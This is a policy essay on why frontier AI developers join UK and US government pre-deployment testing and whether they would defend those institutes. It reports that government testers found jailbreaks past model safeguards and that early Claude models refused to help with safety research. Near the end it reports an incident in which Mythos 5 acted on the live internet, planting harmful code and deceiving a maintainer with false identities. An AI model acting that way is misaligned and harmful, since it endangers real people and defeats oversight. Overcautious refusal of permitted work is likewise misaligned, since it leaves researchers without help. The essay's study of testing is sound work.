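# Why frontier AI companies support government pre-deployment testing, and whether they will defend it

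## What the testing institutes do and what the companies agreed to

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before the developer releases the model to the public. In Britain and the United States, government institutes test models from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers take part voluntarily, and in 2024 several of them asked Congress to write the American institute into law. Their reasons matter because a company that supports testing because it benefits may stop when the benefit ends. Their agreements are also much looser than the rules for drug trials or aircraft certification.

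### The two institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at a summit where leading AI companies also agreed to work with governments on testing new models. The institute is part of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Besides testing models, it does its own safety research and passes information between companies, governments and the public. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. UK AISI publishes a running record of its work, which includes tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026.

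The American institute has had three names in under three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department, after an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department also made the center industry's main point of contact in government and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which led CAISI to become the Center for Advancing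 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center's work has continued under the new name. In October Scale AI published a benchmark of chemistry risks that it had made in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### How a test works

The developer first gives the institute's staff access to an unreleased model. Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters screen for them. These safeguards make it hard for testers to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.

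Testing the safeguards requires a model with its protections on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to catch jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Government testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic's engineers used the findings to strengthen the filters.

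The testing methods range from cheap to very expensive. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the main ones. Automated question sets are the quickest. A second model marks the tested model's answers against a scheme that subject experts wrote. In agent tests, evaluators give the model software tools and a task with many steps. A common format hides a "flag" in a target computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. In red-teaming, human specialists spend long sessions trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who work with the model against people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, so they come closest to measuring how much difference the model would make to a real criminal.

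All this testing has to fit into the short period before a launch, so UK AISI piloted a tiered scheme. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work. A large jump in capability calls for full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. Thorough testing therefore takes up a developer's time before launch even when nobody can order the developer to wait, and the most dangerous models need the longest tests.

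The cyber tests measure whether a model can find flaws in code, write malware and string separate steps into an attack. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models had completed 9 percent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and now completed 50 percent, and that one model tested that year could do tasks intended for experts with more than ten years' experience. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The biology and chemistry tests include writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an early exercise that put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5 to 60 percent over that period. It also reports that testers broke the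 safeguards of the models of the day immediately with basic prompting, while more elaborate jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

The British program also covers effects on society and models' ability to act on their own, while the American program focuses more on national security. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated in September 2026, lists teams for cyber, for chemistry and biology, for AI agent security, and for assessing American and foreign frontier models.

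The developer gets the results before the public does. In the first joint test by the two institutes, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both shared their findings with the company before it released the model on October 22, 2024, according to NIST. The institutes published results on November 19. They had run separate tests of the model's biological abilities, but only the American results appeared, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). UK AISI's policy is to publish a selection of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from across government who work on AI and national security.

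Neither institute gained the power to stop a release, so a developer could sell a model even after receiving an alarming report on it. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not declare any system safe and that it is not responsible for release decisions. In October 2024, UK AISI still thought the science was not mature enough for tests to serve as certification. The American arrangement depends entirely on the companies' consent. The testers' influence came from persuading companies to fix problems, informing the rest of government and sometimes publishing their findings.

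### The American agreements

NIST announced the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. A testing agreement is a voluntary, non-binding memorandum in which a developer offers a testing body access to its models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms. The institute would receive access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes had signed an agreement on joint testing that April.

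The public got only the outline. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* reports that a NIST spokesperson declined a reporter's request for the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities". Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the companies had promised, since they did not know how many days before a launch the access had to begin, which models counted as major, or how easily either side could withdraw.

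The agreements outlived the administration that made them. After the institute became CAISI, the government renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for the technology. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who describes the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" under "updated MOUs". Both companies therefore stayed in when the institute dropped "safety" from its name and took on a new brief. This is better evidence of their willingness to cooperate with whoever is in office than of any attachment to the institute's original purpose.

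Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, joined on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the center would evaluate their models before and after release and conduct security-focused research. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators need secret knowledge to ask a model some questions about weapons or cyberattacks, which is a reason for a government to run these tests and something a private evaluator would struggle to match. NIST also confirmed that developers often provide models with reduced safeguards. The 2024 and 2026 announcements name five companies in total, and Meta is not one of them.

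By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that developers had handed over but not released to the public. NIST gave no breakdown, and its wording seems to include assessments after release, so the number of models that CAISI examined before launch may be well below 40. A month later an executive order added tests of hacking ability. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that these too were voluntary when the White House settled the details in August.

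### An institute without a statute

The American institute owes its existence to an executive order, not an act of Congress. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke or replace it without anyone's approval. The institute can lose its name, tasks or staff in the same way.

Since 2025 the center has received two new names and a new brief and has changed directors several times, all without a vote. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). A November report by the Associated Press, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that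 the center still had no permanent head and was no longer publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently joined the chain of command and that center officials had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers thought this might bring the center more prominence and money, while others feared that political considerations would influence its findings. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

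Statutory authorization, a law that establishes a body and sets its tasks, would change part of this, because the executive could then not abolish the center without an act of Congress. Companies called for such a law in open letters in 2024. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and another that would have lifted the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

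Even if a statute authorized money for the center, Congress would still have to appropriate it, so a hostile majority could withhold the funds without openly abolishing the center. The law would not by itself make a president pick a good director or make the center publish its findings. But it would make the center harder to abolish, because opponents would need a majority in both chambers, whereas a signature is enough now. The British government set up its institute through a policy paper, without an act of Parliament.

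### What the companies might want, and what would count as defending a testing body

Obernolte also has a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would give the center a legal basis and preempt many state AI laws. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In this draft it would last three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A developer that dislikes state rules has a reason to favor such a package, whatever it thinks of testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, touched on this when the company signed in 2024, writing that "for many reasons", which he did not list, it was important for testing to happen "at a national level".

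Another possible reward is liability protection, a legal rule that limits or bars lawsuits against a company that has met a stated condition, such as taking part in testing. Neither of NIST's announcements includes such protection for the signatories.

Legitimacy is the belief among the public, customers and officials that a company's conduct is proper and its claims can be trusted. It requires no new law. UK AISI argued in 2024 that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluator is independent and has no conflict of interest. If that is right, a company that wants to benefit from the institute's credibility has some interest in the institute's independence, and loses something if politicians begin to edit the findings.

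Any of these interests could lead a company to sign a memorandum, but a reliable defender would keep backing a testing body even after doing so became unattractive. The agreements signed in August 2024 are weak evidence that a company would do this, because the government at the time wanted them, their texts stayed private, and the institute could not block a model's release. A company's conduct in four situations would be stronger evidence.

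1. Costly support. Backing the body uses up something that the company could spend elsewhere, such as money, staff time or the goodwill of legislators from whom it also wants other things.
2. A hostile government. The administration wants to cut the body or turn it to other ends, and the company depends on that same administration for contracts or favorable rules.
3. Embarrassing findings. The testers discover a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard in the company's own model, and officials or the public hear of it.
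4. Power over release. The body can delay or block a launch, so that each further week of testing costs the company revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival.

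## Why joining a testing programme differs from defending it

A developer signs a testing agreement when the benefits to itself outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits can include credibility, legal protection, relief from other rules and technical help. The drawbacks are staff time, possible delay, the risk that an unreleased model leaks, and the chance that testers find a problem.

Economists have studied similar choices in environmental policy, where companies often cut pollution further than the law requires. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives. A company may want to discourage campaigners from lobbying for tighter standards, or to bring about standards that hurt its rivals more than itself. It may also want to avoid lawsuits, boycotts and inspections. A company can pursue most of these aims without spending anything to preserve a government programme.

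Defending the testing body is a separate decision. If the body survives, every developer that uses it benefits, whoever paid for the lobbying.

### The free-rider problem

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why companies with a shared interest often fail to act on it. It defines a collective good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. A tariff, for example, raises the price for every producer in an industry, including those that gave nothing to the lobbying campaign. In a large industry, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so self-interested producers will give nothing unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward.

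A law that secured the American center would work much like the tariff, because no company could lobby to save the center for itself alone. If OpenAI paid for the campaign that saved it, Google DeepMind and xAI could still send it their models, though one company's test may delay another's because the center has few testers.

But frontier AI is a small industry, and Olson treated small groups differently. In a small group, one member will pay for the whole good if its own gain exceeds the total cost, and the others then benefit without paying. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In a somewhat larger group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but each notices when another stops contributing. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. Even groups that do provide it usually provide too little, because each member ignores how much its spending benefits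 the others.

The theory therefore allows for some lobbying by AI developers, though probably less than would be best for them jointly, and with one or two companies paying for most of it. Large companies already employ lobbyists, who can bring up the center's budget in a meeting at little extra cost. But those lobbyists also handle matters that concern only their employer, such as a government contract or an export restriction on one of its models. Olson called a company in that position a "group of one" and expected it to act readily, since it keeps the whole gain. When a company has limited goodwill in Washington, its lobbyists will probably put the private matter first.

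### When lobbying pays

Suppose the testing body survives with probability p if a company does nothing, and with probability p + q if the company makes an effort. Let V be what survival is worth to the company over its next-best alternative, and let k be the cost of the effort. Doing nothing has an expected value of pV. Making the effort has an expected value of (p + q)V − k. The second is larger when

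qV > k

This is Olson's condition for a member that acts alone, with uncertainty added. The original probability, p, does not appear in it, so a company may value the center highly and think it in serious danger, yet still do nothing because its own effort would barely change the odds. V also excludes whatever the company could get elsewhere, so a developer that can obtain similar tests from UK AISI or a private evaluator loses less if the American center closes. The cost k includes goodwill as well as money.

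The following numbers are invented. Five developers each value the center's survival at $20 million. Signing a joint letter takes $5,000 of lawyers' and executives' time and raises the center's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. A sustained campaign costs $3 million and raises it by five percentage points.

| Effort by one company | V | q | qV | k | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
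| Joint letter | $20 million | 0.1% | $20,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Sustained campaign | $20 million | 5% | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| Sustained campaign, if relief from state laws depends on testing | $200 million | 5% | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |

The campaign in the second row would be worth $5 million to the five companies together, so they would all gain by splitting the $3 million bill. But suppose each pays $600,000 and each payment buys one percentage point. A company that drops out saves $600,000 and loses only $200,000 in expected value, so each is tempted to drop out. Five companies could perhaps overcome this by promising to pay only if the others do, but this would be hard for five hundred.

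The third row adds preemption. Suppose state AI laws would cost each developer $180 million, and Congress displaces those laws only for developers that the center tests. The center's survival (V) is now worth $200 million to each company, and any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If Congress offers the same relief without requiring tests, each company saves the $180 million whether or not the center survives. V falls back to $20 million, and the campaign is no longer worth funding. The campaign's cost may also rise, because it could use up goodwill with legislators that the company needs for the preemption bill.

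The draft by Obernolte and Trahan puts preemption and testing in one package. After the package passed, however, preemption would give a company a reason to protect the center's budget only if preemption ended when testing stopped.

The same condition shows why the four tests of a reliable defender are hard to pass. A hostile government raises k, while embarrassing findings and delayed launches lower V. Long enough delays can push V below zero, meaning the company would be better off without the testing body. While testing remains voluntary, a company can limit its losses by withdrawing, so it has less reason to attack the body than if the body had legal powers and the company couldn't withdraw. Some companies might still want a body with legal powers if those powers hurt their competitors more.

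### Oversight that burdens rivals

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Companies lack the government's power to compel people, so an industry with political influence tries to use that power against its competitors. He thought an industry would often prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

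His most detailed case concerns trucks, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads ran longer hauls, on which trucks competed less well.

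A rule can do some good and still favour large companies over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators. The American banking rules of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market.

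On this theory, an AI developer would want testing to be compulsory and expensive, and would oppose exemptions. It would want the tests to cover smaller companies and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A voluntary program is a poor barrier because rivals can decline to take part. The present American center would be worth defending mainly because it could become a regulator, and the company would support it more as it gained powers, provided that those powers burdened other companies more.

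In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. The idea goes back to Stigler, although the phrase does not appear in his article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). In a second round of the dispute in August 2026, Sacks, by then out of office, compared an AI regulator to the American offices that license drivers and warned of long queues of models awaiting approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

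The general worry has some basis. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources, and gives AI as a prime example. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition, and that large ones have more often exploited existing rules.

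Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the August criticism that his company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favor smaller ones. Kahn reports that he pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions are evidence against the criticism, because a company that wanted to keep newcomers out would oppose them. But they are weaker evidence than Amodei suggested, because a threshold that spares start-ups still covers the few rivals close enough to threaten Anthropic. An exemption may also just be a concession needed to pass a law. Stigler found that politics tends to favor small firms even in regulation that an industry wants. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent.

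Stigler's theory is also too sweeping to decide the matter by itself. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article and gives his line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

### Oversight that keeps stricter law away

A company may also accept mild oversight because it fears stricter rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by restraining themselves first. Consumers who want a law must spend time and money organizing for it, so they will do so only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Developers would likewise have to spend time and money to save the center.

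Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6. The campaign is worthwhile. But if companies voluntarily provide protection worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies gain as long as their voluntary measures cost them less than the law would have. Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when the threat grew. Outsiders can count pounds of a chemical more easily than they can judge a model test, so an AI developer might calm the public with much less protection.

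If this theory fits AI, developers will join testing programmes when binding rules look likely and offer enough access to satisfy legislators. They will oppose making the tests compulsory and become less interested when a law looks less likely. A government that dislikes AI regulation may cut a testing body's budget and rule out stricter laws. Ruling out those laws would remove the threat that made companies value the body, so V would fall when the body most needed defenders.

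One of the three economists, Lyon (2000), examined arrangements in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to companies that meet environmental goals. The testing agreements offer companies much the same. Earlier papers had treated these arrangements as an inexpensive way to prevent regulation, but *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* showed that they may be weak tools that governments use when opposition has made stronger policy impossible. A company in that position signs because the agreement costs it little, and since it has no stricter rule to fear, it has little reason to defend the program.

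### Belief in the risks

Some people at AI companies may support testing because they think AI is dangerous. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay that provoked Sacks's first accusation. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Clark argued in it that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity.

Such a belief can justify a campaign that the company's own gain would not. In the example above, a $3 million campaign that raises the odds of the center's survival by five points is worth funding only if survival is worth at least $60 million. A leader whose company would gain $20 million would still fund it if he or she valued the benefit to everyone else at another $40 million. Employees can have a similar effect if they would resign when their employer abandoned the center, because the company would then lose researchers by doing nothing.

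Conviction and self-interest can also lead to the same position. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted bars closed on Sundays and the illegal sellers who profited when they were. When one AI company has both motives, its public statements reveal little about them, since a company with purely commercial motives would make the same statements. A hostile administration makes the statements even harder to interpret. A week after Sacks's attack, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, wrote that he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance's recent comments on AI. He may well have meant it, but his company also had good reason to calm the White House.

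Conduct is more informative when different motives would lead a company to act differently. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill to regulate frontier AI. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the company as a supporter alongside labor and AI safety groups. Two business groups opposed the bill outright, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it. Supporting a binding law that much of the industry opposed is hard to reconcile with wanting only to avoid such laws. The bill did not place a very heavy burden on the company, though. Amendments had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and had removed the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments of models for internal use.

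Anthropic was less enthusiastic about an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei explains that he had "mixed feelings" about it because its precise tests would soon have become outdated. That is a fair technical objection, but a company that merely disliked the expense could also have raised it. Anthropic's motive for endorsing SB 53 is just as hard to infer. The company said the choice was between developing rules thoughtfully now and reactively later, which someone could sincerely believe whether they were worried about the risks or about harsher rules.

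A company's choice between two federal bills would reveal more about its motives. Suppose one bill only overrode state AI laws, while the other overrode them and also required developers to submit to tests. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws would back the first bill. One that wanted to burden its rivals would back the second but try to shape the tests in its own favour. A company that believed the risks were real would back the second even if the tests delayed its own models more than its competitors', and would ask for the testers to publish their findings. The amendments a company's lobbyists requested in private would be better evidence of its motives than its press releases.

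## How government testing lends companies credibility

### From a test to a reputation

An outside tester has no sales to protect, so its safety results can persuade people who would discount a developer's own. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and both immediately drew on its reputation. Anthropic's Jack Clark said the collaboration would use the institute's "wide expertise to rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, hoped the joint work would offer a framework "that the rest of the world can build on". Waters quotes both statements in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*. The institute had no results to show under the agreements yet, so the companies were relying almost entirely on its authority as a government body.

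In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman explained why such authority is worth having by distinguishing three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's interests. A bank that buys an AI model, for example, wants some assurance that the model will not leak the bank's data. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the organization is behaving rightly, and following a respectable procedure can earn it even when the outcome is hard to measure. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take an arrangement for granted, as investors do with annual audits of company accounts.

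Government testing mostly gives AI companies moral credibility. Most customers cannot judge a model's safeguards, but they can understand that a public institute examined the model before launch. If testing became as routine as an audit, a company that skipped it would arouse suspicion, so all developers would need a body that could test their models.

The credibility a company gains with customers from a government test depends on several people's choices. The company decides which version of a model to hand over and when, and the institute decides what to test. The company then describes the test in its system card, the safety document it publishes with the model. Journalists reduce that description, or the institute's own report, to a line or two, which is usually all that customers and officials see.

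A British government evaluation lent support to Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company announced that the model was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Many people doubted the claim. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and that others recalled OpenAI's similar warning about GPT-2 in 2019. UK AISI had early access to the model and published its own evaluation. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, grants that there may be some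 truth in the charge of a publicity stunt, but cites the British evaluation as a reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously.

A government test had thus changed what lawyers were telling businesses about an AI company's claim. It is harder to establish whether it changed what anyone bought. The finding was also very convenient for Anthropic, because a model that can break into networks alarms the public but appeals to security teams looking for weaknesses in their own systems. Developers therefore have little reason to dread such findings. The institute's later results could likewise both alarm the public and attract security teams. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten. The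 Decoder adds that the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened this to 4.7 months in February. The institute then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten the faster trend as well.

### What companies put in their system cards

Findings about weak safeguards are less welcome, and the companies have treated them differently. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that the American and British institutes had tested the model before release for dangers in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, but it didn't give the results.

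OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 went further, reporting that both institutes had tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities, along with its safeguards. OpenAI had also given the British testers unpublished information, including the reasoning of the models that monitor GPT-5's output. The British testers found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's own refusals, and one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote that it was fixing this one, and added its own reassurance that anyone developing such an attack would in practice have triggered many warnings and lost their account.

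Google mentioned government testing the most briefly. In its November 2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3, it said in part of a sentence that bodies such as UK AISI had received early access, and named some private firms that had also assessed the model. It did not give UK AISI's findings.

In all three cases the company chose the words. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it reports the findings of government and private testers in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore decides which findings are relevant. When a card reports no findings, readers cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or the company left something out.

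The institutes' own published reports are a partial check. Their first joint report, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases, a result Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to advertise. The second, on OpenAI's o1 that December, covered capabilities and found that the model solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. Both reports compare the new model with its competitors, which a company can avoid doing in its own account when the comparison is unflattering.

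The British institute, UK AISI, has continued to publish results on named models. It tested three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, for signs that they would misbehave given the chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, mainly examines whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The tests confirmed no sabotage in any of four models, but the early Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with such research at all. The institute published both findings, whereas a company's marketing department would report only the first.

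The American center has done less to earn this kind of trust. The Associated Press found that by November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research. In September 2025 the center published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models it judged inferior to American ones in performance, cost and security. That is weak evidence of independence, because DeepSeek was not a partner that might withdraw its models and the American government had good reason to welcome the conclusion. An American test may still help a developer with officials, who can see results that the public cannot, but a British test has been a stronger signal to customers.

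### Why the tester must be able to give bad news

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose customers believe that half of all new models have adequate safeguards. If a tester passes every model, customers learn nothing from a pass. If it passes 90 percent of the models with adequate safeguards and 30 percent of the rest, a model that passes has a 75 percent chance of having adequate safeguards. If it passes only 10 percent of the rest, the chance rises to 90 percent. A company therefore gains credibility from passing only because the tester could have failed its model.

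Yet each company would like that possibility to be as small as customers will tolerate. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, modeled how a product's owner chooses a certifier. In their model, some certifiers care mostly about users and others lean toward the owner. Users know which are which, and adopt the product only if a certifier's approval makes them expect to benefit. The owner picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade them.

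A simplified version shows how the choice depends on reputation. Let a customer's gain from a model be r + h, where r reflects the developer's reputation and h is a hidden quality, equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10. A tester discovers h and passes the model if h is at least t, so a higher t means a stricter tester. Among models that pass, the average h is (t + 10)/2. Customers will adopt a model that has passed if

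r + (t + 10)/2 ≥ 0

A developer with a fairly good reputation, r = −2, can choose a tester with t = −6 and will pass 80 percent of the time. A developer with a bad reputation, r = −6, needs t = 2 and will pass only 40 percent of the time. If that developer makes a concession to customers worth 2, such as a lower price or stronger guarantees, it can use a tester with t = −2 and pass 60 percent of the time.

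The least trusted companies therefore have the most to gain from a strict tester. In this model, a scandal should push a developer toward tougher scrutiny and larger concessions, provided that customers can tell a tough tester from an easy one. That is difficult for outsiders in AI, because the American agreements are private and UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, for good reasons. A company could in principle negotiate gentle terms with a tester that the public believes to be strict, and gain credibility that the test didn't justify.

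Membership in a voluntary scheme can mislead people in much the same way. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry needed to recover public trust. In 1989, its trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program with codes of practice that every member had to accept. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined whether members then became cleaner. They used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Then they compared members' progress with that of nonmembers.

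Companies were more likely to take part if they were larger, had well-known names, or polluted more than others in their sectors. The industry grew cleaner over the period, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the program had sped up its members' progress, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let poor performers protect themselves with the program's good name.

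The AI testing agreements also lack sanctions, so a company deserves little credit just for signing one. But the parallel is imperfect, because Responsible Care did not send government scientists into members' plants in its first years. UK AISI tests the product itself and can publish what it finds, which makes it harder for a careless developer to hide problems. How much protection this offers depends on what happens when the institute finds something bad.

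### The British findings on Claude Mythos 5

On August 4, 2026, the institute published such a finding. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs a model acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 of these unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to deceive the person responsible for the project. That person refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

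Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. A reader of the card would not have expected Mythos 5 to misbehave in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, as it did in the British tests. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because the British testers had switched off the filters against cyber misuse and chosen a hard task.

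The institute also reported its own mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access open, an error in some runs made the task look impossible to solve legitimately, and it had no monitoring that could stop a run in progress. It planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope. Publishing all this made the institute more believable, because it showed that the institute was willing to embarrass itself as well as its partners, but it also gave the companies a ready excuse.

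OpenAI confirmed the findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's first response leaned toward the excuse by directing attention to the test. The company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later became more candid. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis of this incident and of three others in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. By then, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged that the model's behavior was partly to blame and had paused some external cyber evaluations.

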